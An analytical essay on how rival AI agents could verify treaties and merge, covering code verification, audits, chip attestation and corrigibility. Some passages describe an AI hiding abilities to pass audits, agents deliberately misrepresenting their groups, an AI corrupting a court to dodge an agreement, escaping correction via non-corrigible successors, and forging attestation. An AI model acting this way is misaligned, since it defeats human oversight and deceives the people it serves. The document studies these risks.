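Even if the file is genuine, B still has to work out what the program will do. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no method can correctly determine for every program whether it behaves in a given way. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.

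*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. Suppose B had a perfect checker that labelled every program "peaceful" or "hostile". A could write a program that runs the checker on its own text, then attacks if the label is "peaceful" and holds fire if it is "hostile". The checker would be wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

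B may still be able to verify a treaty, because the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. B has to check just one, and it can refuse any program that comes without a proof of good behaviour. FairBot does this by defecting when it finds no proof. The theorem also applies only to questions about what a program does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that questions about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, are still decidable. CliqueBot's test is one of these, since it checks only whether two texts are identical.

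Whatever axioms the parties agree on, Gödel's theorem implies that some safe programs cannot be proved safe. If proofs are required, an honest A might therefore have to give up its best program for a simpler one.

Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts already proven to have the required property, combined in ways that preserve it. They also describe a filter that checks each output of a larger system and replaces any that fail with a harmless one. A's AI could then plan by any method, as long as every launch order went through a filter that B had checked. The hard part is defining which orders the filter should block.

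George Necula's 1998 thesis introduced proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it meets a stated requirement, and the recipient's computer checks the proof. Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one can be extremely difficult. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a proof checker that takes only 300 lines of Python. Easy checking is especially useful when the parties are unequal, because a weak B could check a proof that only a much more capable A could have found.

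But *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay on agents that exchange code, warns that a proof guarantees only what its theorem states. A program that provably never fires a missile at B might still shut down B's power grid, and if A is more capable, it is more likely than B to notice such a gap. Machine-checked proofs in cryptography have the same weakness. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) observes that human experts often have to check whether the theorem is worded correctly.

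A faulty compiler (the program that translates readable code into machine code) can also break a property that held in the original code. The parties could use a compiler that someone has proved correct, or one that produces a new proof for the machine code.

### When the code is a neural network

These methods suit orderly programs. In a short forum post, Joey Marcellino objected that a superintelligence's "source code" is likely to be a neural network, though a commenter doubted that this would still be true deep into an intelligence explosion. Tegmark and Omohundro would use neural networks to discover knowledge and methods, then have AI rewrite the results as ordinary code with proofs. That would solve B's problem if it worked, but it is a research proposal, and A might lose a lot of ability when it was rewritten.

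For a simple network that makes one pass from input to output, the main obstacle is the number of possible inputs, not Rice's theorem. The network always finishes and its possible inputs are finite, so B could in principle test them all. But an input of 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, has about 10³⁰ possible values. A machine that tested a billion billion of them per second would need 40,000 years.

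Better methods may not help enough. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal that checking such a network over all its inputs is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of difficult search problems. For systems that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable. An AI agent may be one of these systems even if the network inside it isn't, because the agent runs the network in a loop.

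Researchers therefore look for evidence about a network's goals instead of proof. They study what happens inside the network (interpretability) and search for goals it should not have (alignment auditing). *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four separate teams to find it with interpretability and prompting tools. Marks and colleagues reported that three teams succeeded and that the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. This suggests that B's auditors would need access to the network itself.

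*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* notes that audits usually test for a fixed list of values or a single known objective. Its method, Obj-Disco, looks for objectives without such a list. In one example, it found that a model's objectives included clearer practical advice, longer answers and, with a much smaller weight, more permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. This is a useful advance, but auditing a treaty partner's AI is harder than auditing a model with a planted quirk, because the partner would know about the audit in advance and could design its AI to pass.

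The AI might also hide its abilities on its own initiative. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says it may be impossible to show that tests have brought out everything a sufficiently advanced system can do, and that current tests can't establish what a model is inclined to do. An audit can therefore give B a good reason to reject A's AI, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the AI is safe.

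### Signed statements from the chip

Suppose B is satisfied with the file. It can use remote attestation to check whether A's hardware is running it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes attestation as proof that a program is running as expected, for a verifier who cannot inspect the machine directly. In outline, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a matching public key.
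2. When the chip loads a program, a protected part of it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes.
3. B sends the chip a new random number, so that A can't reuse an old answer.
4. The chip uses its secret key to sign the fingerprint together with B's number.
5. B checks the signature with the public key, and compares the fingerprint with that of the file it has studied.

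The method works for neural networks too, because a chip can compute a fingerprint of the weights, the numbers that determine what a network does. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this fingerprint to confirm that the model a country deploys is the one that evaluators tested. The fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show how it will behave, so attestation can't replace B's study of the code.

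The main weakness is that A owns the building and so has physical access to the machines. Engineers designed these protected areas to resist malicious software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that their design does not secure them against someone with physical access, so a cloud company's customers have to trust it to guard the machines. If A extracts a chip's secret key, it can sign any statement it likes.

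Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated attestation of AI workloads as still needing research before governments could rely on it. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an earlier system of this kind. Ansari noted that the version in Nvidia's H100 chip did not yet work across several chips, although training a leading model takes thousands. Ansari recommends a standard that requires tampering to leave traces, as it does on the seals nuclear inspectors use, because no chip is likely to withstand a determined government.

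Attestation also covers only the moment when the chip signs, so A could load another program a minute later. B could ask for a new statement every few seconds, but would still learn of the change only after A had made it. Chips that run only approved software would protect B better, but they would need safeguards against cloning a program or reinstalling an older version (rollback). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a design that adds rollback protection, a trusted clock and secure migration in about 750 lines of code.

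Alternatively, the chip could stop working unless someone regularly renewed its licence. If B held a veto over renewal, A could not keep using a chip after shutting B out. But B could then disable A's computers during a quarrel, and Ansari expects many states to reject an arrangement that gives a rival so much leverage. In a related proposal, a large training run could start only after every party had signed, but nobody has built a prototype.

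An AI that keeps learning is harder to check, because every update changes its fingerprint. The parties would have to either approve each update or agree on a procedure for making updates. If they agreed on a procedure, B would have to check what it could turn the AI into.

### If one side can forge a signature

All of these methods depend on digital signatures, which nobody should be able to produce without the secret key. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are not affected. The statement does not name the algorithms or reveal the methods, so outsiders cannot tell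 whether the signatures in AI chips are at risk.

Companies can replace cryptography in software fairly quickly, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. Cryptography built into chips is harder to replace because, as Ansari notes, changing a method that is part of the circuitry means replacing the hardware.

Newer methods may also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The attack did not affect any system in use.

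The danger for two rivals, A and B, is that A might be able to break a signature scheme without B knowing. A could then run any program it liked and still pass every check B made. Suppose B initially thinks A is as likely to cheat as to be honest. An honest A always passes the check. A cheating A passes only if it can forge the signature, which B thinks is 10 per cent likely. After a pass, the probability that A is honest is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent. If B instead thinks A has an even chance of being able to forge signatures, a pass raises its confidence only to 67 per cent. Repeating the check does not help, because an A that can forge one signature can forge the next.

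B could require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so A would have to break both. It could also send people to examine a sample of the chips. Two companies have just found such weaknesses independently, so A might not keep its advantage for long, but a short time could be enough for a surprise attack.

### Looking for other machines

B could check one data centre perfectly and still not know that another exists. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think finding unknown data centres is the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. They measure a data centre's computing power by the number of H100 chips needed to match it.

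A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually detect. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a test sample and missed every smaller one. A site equivalent to 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. If A hides its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret ones equivalent to between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

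B can also look for chips instead of buildings. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million, or 5 per cent of the total, untraced. The AI Futures Project expects America and China to miss only 1.5 per cent, but that would still be about 300,000 chips.

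New chips are easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and check its location later. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using such location checks to enforce American export controls. This would also test the checks for use in future AI treaties.

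People can do much of this checking without new technology. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by America and China in which any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, countries would have 120 days to move such groups of chips to declared sites, and a majority of a 15-member council could approve an inspection of a suspicious site.

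Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the work a data centre has declared, or record what passes through its cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that records this traffic without relying on a processor both sides trust. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors can have the whole site switched off if nothing else gives enough assurance.

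These are still proposals, meant mainly to limit or prevent the development of superintelligence. A treaty between superintelligences would need the same information about chips and much more about programs. Ansari found that the technologies most useful for verifying treaties were also the least mature. For example, on-chip meters that count calculations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

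Scher and Thiergart doubt that any verification system designed today would withstand superintelligence, which might invent a way to make advanced chips outside the supply chain that inspectors watch. Imperfect detection would not deter a rival from a secret project that could let it win outright.

### Showing strength without showing weakness

Inspection can also harm the side that allows it. If B can read A's code, B may find flaws to exploit, and if B can copy A's weights, B can steal the AI. Scher and Thiergart advise countries to keep AI chips away from military sites so that inspectors don't have to enter those sites. They also suggest that rivals could jointly build an AI evaluator that would inspect everything and report only its conclusion. Both sides would then have to trust the evaluator.

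*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, offers another solution, which it illustrates with a war over territory. In a version with invented numbers, A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A weak B would win a war with probability 0.3 and a strong B with probability 0.6, so war is worth 20 to a weak B and 50 to a strong one. A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B is weak and a 20 per cent chance that B is strong.

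A makes a single offer. If it offers 50, B accepts whether weak or strong, and A keeps 50. If it offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B fights and A expects only 30. The low offer is worth 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 to A, so A makes it, which leads to war if B is strong.

A strong B could let inspectors see its army, but they would also learn which of two sites is B's weak point. If A attacks the right site, A gains 15 and B loses 25. If A attacks the wrong one, A loses 20. A would not attack on a guess, because it would lose 2.5 on average, but it would attack if it knew the site. Even if the inspection persuaded A to offer 55, the attack would leave B with 30. That is less than B expects from war, so B refuses the inspection and fights.

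With conditional disclosure, each side submits a program that reads the other's before revealing anything. B's program discloses B's strength and weak point only if A's program will offer a strong B 55 and not exploit the weak point. A's program accepts these terms only if B's program discloses. When B is strong, A gets 45 instead of 30, and B gets 55 instead of 50. When B is weak, it still gets 20.

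DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such programs can support any feasible outcome in which each player does at least as well as it would if the others punished it while keeping their own secrets. Their practical version cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, an idea taken from the grounded FairBot. If that probability is 1 per cent and no payoff exceeds 100, a player could gain at most about 2 points by cheating.

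The scheme has demanding requirements. B must be able to prove its strength, so that a weak B can't pose as a strong one. The program A submits must really control what A does, which B can't know without solving the problems of authenticity and execution described above. The program B submits must not reveal B's secrets. To prevent this, B could keep its strategy and its private information in separate modules. Alternatively, copies of the two agents could examine each other inside a sealed computer that erases its contents if either copy tries to send out anything the other side's program has refused to disclose.

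Both parties would have to trust that computer, so they might need to build it together. DiGiovanni and Clifton also warn that separately trained neural networks may be unable to interpret each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. They present the scheme as an ideal that no current AI system or human institution can meet.

The table shows how far each method answers B's four questions.

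| Method | Is the copy genuine? | Is it running now? | Will it run later? | Is anything hidden elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | No | No | No, but it shows what the code will do if it stays in place | No |
| Interpretability and audits | No | No | No, but they give some evidence of how the network would behave | No |
| Attestation | Yes, if the chip and its signatures are secure | Yes, on the same condition | Only if the chip can run nothing else | No |
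| On-site inspection | Partly, if inspectors can examine the machines | Partly, while they have access | Only as long as access continues | Only at sites they can enter |
| Chip tracking and satellite searches | No | No | No | Partly, since small or well-hidden sites may escape |
| Conditional disclosure | Assumes that it is | Assumes that it is | Assumes that it will | Only if the other side can prove what it discloses |

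## Would the merged agent stay faithful to the groups it was built for?

If every check succeeds, A and B know what each other's agents are running and understand the joint successor before they hand over their resources. They can then be confident that the successor will pursue whatever the two agents put into it, but the people behind the agents might not want what it pursues. An agent can misread its group, the group can lose its power to correct mistakes in the merger, and the world and the group's values can change afterwards.

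### When an agent misreads its group

Suppose group A loves old forests. Its agent has inferred from how A's members vote and where they travel that they love trees. The joint successor, which gives both groups equal weight, must choose between a timber plantation and an old forest.

| | Plantation | Old forest |
|---|---|---|
| Value to A, according to its agent | 8 | 7 |
| Real value to A | 2 | 9 |
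| Value to B | 6 | 5 |

On the agent's figures the plantation wins by 14 to 12. On the real figures the forest would have won by 14 to 8.

While the agent worked for A alone, people could have looked at the first plantation, complained and retrained the agent. The merger replaces that agent with a successor that has no reason to act on the complaint unless its designers gave it one. B's inspection would not have caught the error either. B checks that the successor contains the utility function A's agent supplied, which it does, and B gains a point from the mistake.

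An agent could also misrepresent its group deliberately, as both AIs do when they design their joint successor in *AI 2027*.

An agent's permanent error may still be smaller than the errors that would build up over generations without it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) suggests that a group might prefer to hand over its values imperfectly once, to an AI that never has to pass them on, rather than imperfectly in every generation. If each generation passed on 95 per cent of the founders' values, 77 per cent would remain after five generations and 8 per cent after fifty. An agent that captured 80 per cent and kept it would preserve more of those values from the fifth generation on.

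This comparison treats every change as a loss, though later generations may drop a value because they have learned it was mistaken. It also treats 80 per cent of a group's values as worth 80 per cent of the whole, but A's agent was right that its people liked trees and still missed what mattered to them.

### Giving up the off-switch

The usual safeguard against such errors is to keep an agent corrigible, or open to shutdown and correction by people. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai saw this safeguard as an obstacle to merging. A corrigible agent must also keep its successors corrigible, or it could escape correction by building one that isn't. Suppose A's agent is corrigible and B's is not. If their joint successor accepts correction from A's people, they can shut down an agent that also acts for B. If it doesn't, A's agent has violated the requirement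 to keep its successors corrigible.

Dai argued more broadly that the ability to coordinate is probably an important part of an AI's competitiveness, so a safety method that blocks mergers would make an AI less competitive. If three of four equal rivals merge, and the fourth stays out so that its people keep control, the fourth faces a single agent three times as strong. Its people may then feel they have to give up control to join.

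The groups could instead share the right to correct the successor. If either group can shut it down alone, a serious error is easy to stop. But a group that came to expect a better outcome from a shutdown than from the bargain could threaten to shut the successor down unless it got better terms. The bargain would last only while both groups preferred it to a shutdown, so it would again be a self-enforcing agreement.

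Requiring both groups to consent to repairs creates a different problem. Suppose the successor is meant to give A 60 and B 40, but it misreads A's values, so A gets only 20 and B gets 45. A repair would raise the total from 65 to 100, but B can withhold consent until A offers something in return. If they split the gain of 35 equally, as the Nash solution prescribes, A ends up with 37.5 and B with 62.5. An honest mistake has then reduced A's share by more than a third and given B a reason to hope for more such mistakes.

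The groups could agree in advance that any repair must restore the 60–40 split, though somebody would then have to decide whether a proposed change was a repair or a new demand. With that rule, shared rights seem a reasonable answer to Dai when every party wants human control. They are a poor answer when one agent is not accountable to any humans, because that agent gains nothing by giving people an off-switch unless they give it a larger share in return.

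### Clauses for a future nobody can picture

No agreement covers everything, and deciding what counts as a repair is one example of this problem. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* examines how contracts signed before advanced AI could survive its arrival, and separates uncertainty from two harder conditions. Someone who tosses a coin is uncertain but can list both results. Someone who rolls an unseen die with an unknown number of sides can't say whether a seven is possible, which O'Keefe calls indeterminacy. Someone traveling to Uzbekistan for the first time may be sure of the destination but still find it unfamiliar. Parties can write a clause for each outcome they can list and understand, but not for outcomes they haven't thought of or wouldn't understand.

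Suppose A and B agree to equal shares of all "usable" galaxies. They can reach 100, of which 60 are bright and 40 are too dim for either side to use. A thousand years later, the successor finds a way to use the dim ones, but only for the slow computing that A's group values. If "usable" means usable by both groups, each gets 30 bright galaxies and the treaty doesn't cover the dim ones. Only A wants those, so A might end up with 70 galaxies and B with 30. If "usable" means usable by at least one group, all 100 count and each side gets 50, with A taking the 40 dim galaxies and 10 bright ones, and B taking 50 bright ones. The successor has to choose between these meanings, and its choice determines which group gets 20 of the bright galaxies.

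Courts regularly make such choices. O'Keefe gives an example from a standard statement of American contract law, in which a shipowner agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a flat rate. If war closes the Suez Canal and lengthens the voyage from 10,000 miles to 13,000, the owner must still complete it for the same price. But if rebels unexpectedly threaten to sink every ship bound for the port, the owner may refuse to sail. A judge decides which events have destroyed a basic assumption of the contract. The joint successor would both make that decision and carry it out.

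O'Keefe mainly advises letting later decision-makers settle some questions when they know more, but binding them with standards chosen now. The galaxy clause could require that each group be able to pursue its aims to the same extent. However, vague standards often get their meaning from custom, and there is no custom yet for dividing galaxies. One American court upheld a duty to market books with "due professional skill" because the publishing industry has standards to compare with. Another refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their "best efforts" to agree on a renewal, because it had nothing to measure their efforts against.

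The terms of a merged utility function can be just as unclear, even though it ranks every outcome and needs no clause about galaxies. Suppose B's group values happy lives, and the successor learns to run a thousand identical copies of one happy mind. If the copies count as a thousand lives, the successor should fill B's share of the universe with them, but if they count as one, doing so would waste almost all of that share. Forethought raises the same worry about AI in general. Most goals depend on other concepts, and nobody knows what happens to a goal when those concepts change.

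Gaps in an agreement are more dangerous when a very capable agent is looking for them. Suppose two AI companies, X and Y, are considering an agreement to share their future profits. Y's AI aims to enrich Y's shareholders and has no particular respect for the law. It could set up a hidden business that sends cheques straight to the shareholders, so the money never passes through Y and X has no claim on it. It could also corrupt the court that hears X's complaint. X won't sign the agreement if it foresees this.

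The companies could promise to use only AIs that obey the law and consider themselves bound by the agreement, and have a neutral inspector confirm it. They could also agree to settle every ambiguity in favour of tighter limits on the AIs. That rule might keep the successor away from the dim galaxies altogether, which is safe but wastes 40 per cent of all the galaxies. A full merger leaves no separate agent working for Y, so this kind of cheating matters most before the handover and in agreements that stop short of a full merger.

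### When the groups change their minds

Suppose that fifty years after the merger, A's people come to believe that digital minds can suffer. A successor that pursues the values A held when it signed will ignore this concern, however good their reasons, while one that follows A's reflection (A's continuing effort to work out what it values) will take it into account.

But a successor that accepts revised values also gives each group a reason to misstate them. Suppose A and B have equal weight, and each values a share of the universe at its square root, so getting nothing scores 0 and getting everything scores 1. The successor divides the universe equally. A's people then falsely report that, on reflection, they regard any share below 80 per cent as worthless and any share of 80 per cent or more as perfect. Giving A 80 per cent now produces a weighted total of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.72. If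 A gets less than that, the highest possible total is 0.5, from giving everything to B. So the successor gives A 80 per cent. B's people can see how A did it and will soon misstate their own values too.

One protection is to fix each group's share and let its values affect only what happens inside that share. This removes the reward for exaggerating, but it gives up much of the benefit of merging, such as gains from combined designs. Groups that expect to change their minds a lot may think the loss worthwhile.

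The successor could also do the reflecting itself, using a detailed model of each group, so that nobody could gain by making announcements. OscarD's proposal for a consensus superintelligence would go furthest in this direction, since America and China would merge little besides a process of moral reflection. But unlike a fixed mistake about forests, a small flaw in this process could grow, because each round of reflection starts from the values the previous round produced.

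It is also unclear whom the successor should model. The founders who signed will eventually be a tiny part of the group, or dead. A successor that does what they would have wanted may be faithful to them while overruling all the group's current members.

### Keeping a bargain for a million years

All these errors matter more the longer the successor lasts, and it could last a very long time. Forethought argues that AI as capable as humans would make it possible to preserve complicated values in full detail. If most of the world's economic and military powers created an institution to pursue those values, and gave it the means to defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. Forethought argues only that this is feasible and does not try to show that anyone will do it.

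Storing the values is the easiest part. If each copy of a file has a 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point, a computer that compares three independent copies and follows the majority has about a 0.03 per cent chance of a wrong reading. With five copies, the chance falls to 0.001 per cent. Copies on different continents would also survive a local disaster. The institution could store whole artificial minds, which is more useful than storing text because people could ask a stored mind about technologies nobody had imagined when it was made, as readers of the Bible can't do with its writers.

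Keeping an AI's values stable while it learns is harder. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that new experience can change, and an AI's values may be similar. Forethought suggests restarting the original version of the AI for each difficult decision. The institution could start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and let them discuss the case. If their verdicts depended on the order, it would suspect that their values had drifted. As a last resort, the institution could avoid any argument that unsettled its AIs, even if that meant stopping progress in philosophy. Values that would not survive careful thought could then last for as long as the institution prevented such thought.

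Forethought considers its arguments about storage and defence solid, but is less certain about giving an AI the intended values and keeping them from drifting. It still thinks a society lasting a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible, barring an encounter with aliens. Faithfulness depends on the less certain steps of setting and preserving the AI's values, so a successor could be very good at surviving but represent its groups poorly.

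Permanence is valuable because even a small risk of collapse adds up over time. A treaty with a 1 per cent chance of collapse each century has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 100,000. If a collapse means war or conquest, a weaker group has good reason to want something more durable. But any misread value or badly worded clause would last as long as the agreement itself.

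Forethought describes a middle course, in which an institution resists every source of change except a few that its founders approve, such as votes or moral reflection. The institution could also begin with enough stability to last a few decades and add more as people became surer of what they wanted. Starting this way suits groups whose relative strength will stay about the same, but a group that expects to grow weaker would rather have its guarantee at the start.

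### Leaving a way out

An escape clause lets the parties cancel or change the bargain under stated conditions. Forethought's essay on early deals notes that courts already release people from some contracts, such as those signed by mistake or under duress, and suggests that deals about the far future could allow broader grounds. The parties might name a future AI model and agree to cancel the deal if that model finds it badly conceived. The model would have to distinguish poor judgement from bad luck, because a deal can lose money without having been a mistake, as when a homeowner buys fire insurance and the house never burns down.

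States have limited their own right to leave treaties when circumstances change. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can withdraw after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw, but not from a treaty that sets a boundary. A treaty that divides up galaxies looks very much like a boundary treaty. Even for other treaties, O'Keefe cites a legal scholar's finding that nobody had ever won a court case by arguing that circumstances had fundamentally changed.

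An exit clause calls for caution because it brings back the commitment problem. Suppose A and B accept a 60–40 split, but either may take back its resources after fifty years. By then A would win a war with probability 0.85. If each side still loses 10 by fighting, war is worth 75 to A and 5 to B. A can threaten to leave, and the Nash split becomes 85–15. B can foresee this when it signs, so it can expect the 60–40 split to last only fifty years.

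O'Keefe suggests that contracts can protect the weaker side by making the stronger one pay heavily if renegotiation fails. In this case, a fee of 25 from A to B would make leaving worth 50 to A and 30 to B, as at the start, and the Nash split would return to 60–40. The successor could collect the fee before it released A's resources. But if A won the war that followed, it could take the fee back.

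It seems safer to let a group change the successor's instructions but not take back its resources. A's people could then correct a mistake about their forests, but they could not use the clause to rebuild an army. They would still depend on the successor to accept that their complaint met the conditions, and they would have no forces of their own if it refused.

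## Do these arrangements remove the need for a guardian or move it?

A group that must take its complaint to a machine it can't overpower is in much the same position as a citizen before a court. The groups set out to do without a guardian but seem to have built one. Looking at all of a guardian's jobs, not only punishing cheats, helps show how far this is true of each arrangement.

| Job | Self-interest | Code reading | Joint successor |
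|---|---|---|---|
| Run procedures honestly | The parties themselves, or a neutral party for lotteries and escrow | Whatever computer runs the submitted programs | The successor |
| Detect breaches | Each party watches the others | The programs, once someone has confirmed that they are the real ones | All parties during construction, then the successor |
| Punish breaches | The victim, by ending cooperation | The other program, in the same round | The successor |
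| Settle unclear terms | Each party decides for itself | Nobody, if the programs don't cover the case | The successor |
| Deal with newcomers and outsiders | Each party separately | Each program by its own rule, and CliqueBot treats every newcomer as an enemy | The successor, on behalf of everyone |
| Amend the rules | The parties, by bargaining again | The parties, by agreeing on new programs | The successor, under conditions its designers wrote |

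Relying on self-interest comes closest to removing the need for a guardian, but it fails against an attack that destroys the victim. Having the parties read each other's code covers that case, but they need outside help to run and confirm the programs. A joint successor takes over nearly all of the guardian's jobs itself.

### Why the guardian seems only to have moved

Program games rely on a trustworthy shared computer, and Dai's construction game relies on a trustworthy construction service. If the operator of the shared computer secretly swapped A's program for one that defects, A would get 3 and B would get 0, so the operator could sell this advantage to either side. Real rivals would need a reason to trust the operator, which is the same problem they had with a guardian.

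A joint successor is more obviously a guardian. *What is a Singleton?* (Nick Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, whose powers include preventing any threat to its own supremacy and controlling the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A successor that holds both sides' weapons and decides which group gets which galaxies has both powers. It would fall short of the definition only if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach, and even then it would be a guardian over the groups that built it.

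Bostrom's definition of a singleton also covers arrangements with no central machine. If enough agents followed a moral code that required them to favour others who followed it, and they could monitor each other well enough, outsiders might benefit from joining. The code could then spread everywhere and count as a singleton. A population of FairBots would be a simple version, since each cooperates only with programs it can prove will cooperate. A commenter on a blog post about singletons objected that the world already has one under such a broad definition.

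Plex, an AI safety researcher, and Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discussed the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, superintelligences that run a society in which people live well. Plex regards the Minds as a kind of singleton. No single Mind oversees the rest, but they have something like merged values, and they would unite to stop any Mind that did something repulsive. Plex argued that without such joint punishment, the Minds that used the fewest resources to look after people would gradually outcompete the others.

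Tang accepted that argument but hoped to build order from the bottom up, with AI stewards that each care only about their own community. Plex doubted that a powerful steward would keep to its own community for long. A novel can't settle this, but the example shows that the Minds would still share a guardian's job if they merged their values but not their bodies.

### The last two blocs

When agents merge by rewriting themselves, a trusted third party has to check the change. In 2008, Dai asked who that third party would be once only two blocs were left.

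A third party with no stake in a merger is hard to find, even when there are plenty of candidates. Suppose three blocs have strengths of 40, 30 and 30, and the two smaller ones ask the largest to verify their merger. If it verifies the merger honestly, it stops being the strongest power and faces a rival with a strength of 60. It would rather report a fault that doesn't exist, or overlook one that will cripple the merged agent.

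Game theorists have studied whether players can talk among themselves instead of relying on a trusted mediator, who listens to each player privately and then advises each one what to do. As *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) recounts, Forges and Barany proved in the early 1990s that four or more players can reproduce any equilibrium that a mediator makes possible. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) gives a more general threshold. If up to k players may cheat together for gain, and another t may do anything, the method needs more than 3k + 3t players, which is four to withstand one such player and seven to withstand two. With fewer, no method works in general unless the players know each other's utilities.

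Each merger therefore leaves fewer players to stand in for a mediator, and two blocs are too few for the general method. Cryptography reduces the number of players required, but four are still too few if one may cheat and another may act erratically. These theorems also cover only communication. The mediator they replace gives advice but doesn't punish anyone, so even a group large enough to do without a mediator might still need an enforcer.

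Two blocs can avoid part of Dai's question by building a new machine together, because each can watch the other. But if they disagree about whether a component is safe, nobody can settle the dispute, so they can only discard the component and try another.

### What the parties gain by building it themselves

One thing the parties get in return is a say in the guardian's mandate. Rivals who build a successor agree on its terms while each can still refuse, whereas the winner of a war could set up a guardian on whatever terms it liked. Bostrom notes that a singleton created before anyone gains a decisive advantage could share the benefits more equally.

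The mandate can also be narrow. Bostrom describes a superintelligent singleton that the people living under it barely notice, because it enforces only a few background conditions, such as security. Two groups could build one that stops attacks and otherwise lets each group use its own resources. They would lose the gains from combined designs, but a mistake about what either group values would do much less damage.

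A second gain is that the parties need trust mainly while the successor is being built, whereas they must watch a human guardian for as long as it rules. If the guardian has a 1 per cent chance each year of taking a bribe or falling under one side's control, the chance of this happening within a century is 63 per cent. A successor with stable values would need one very thorough check, although the parties may never be sure that its values are stable.

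If its designers succeed, the successor also has no competing interests of its own, whereas human rulers want money, safety and power for their families. In the comments on *Singletons Rule OK*, a 2008 post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, one reader cited Lord Acton's warning that power corrupts and asked who could be trusted to write the first constitution. Someone replied that Acton's rule describes humans and that an AI would not develop human corruption by accident, but conceded that trusting the people who set up the AI is a harder problem.

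That concession seems right. A joint successor replaces the danger that a guardian will become corrupt with the danger that its makers will build it badly, by mistake or on purpose. The second danger is easier to guard against if the rivals can inspect the whole design before they give up their power. If they can't, they are better off with a guardian they can still resist.

### One large risk or many small ones

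Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the successor is badly built and everything is lost, while staying separate carries a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a war that destroys everything. The chance of such a war within n years is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 5 per cent after about 51 years. On these invented numbers, separation is safer for groups that care only about the next few decades, and the successor is safer for groups that care about the next thousand years.

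The table shows how long it takes for the risk of separation to catch up under different assumptions.

| Chance of a badly built successor | War risk of 1% a year | War risk of 0.1% a year | War risk of 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| 5% | 5 years | 51 years | 513 years |
| 20% | 22 years | 223 years | 2,231 years |

The answer is about equally sensitive to both numbers, and nobody knows either to within a factor of ten. It also depends on several things that are not in the table.

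**The successor may fail later.** If a well-built successor still has a 0.02 per cent chance of failing each year, separation becomes the more dangerous choice after 64 years instead of 51. If the successor's yearly risk of failing is as high as the risk of war, separation never becomes the more dangerous choice.

War may become less likely as the rivals get better at inspecting each other. Suppose its yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and falls by a fiftieth of its value every year. The total risk over all future time is then about 4.9 per cent, so the rivals could stay separate forever and run slightly less risk than they would by building the successor.

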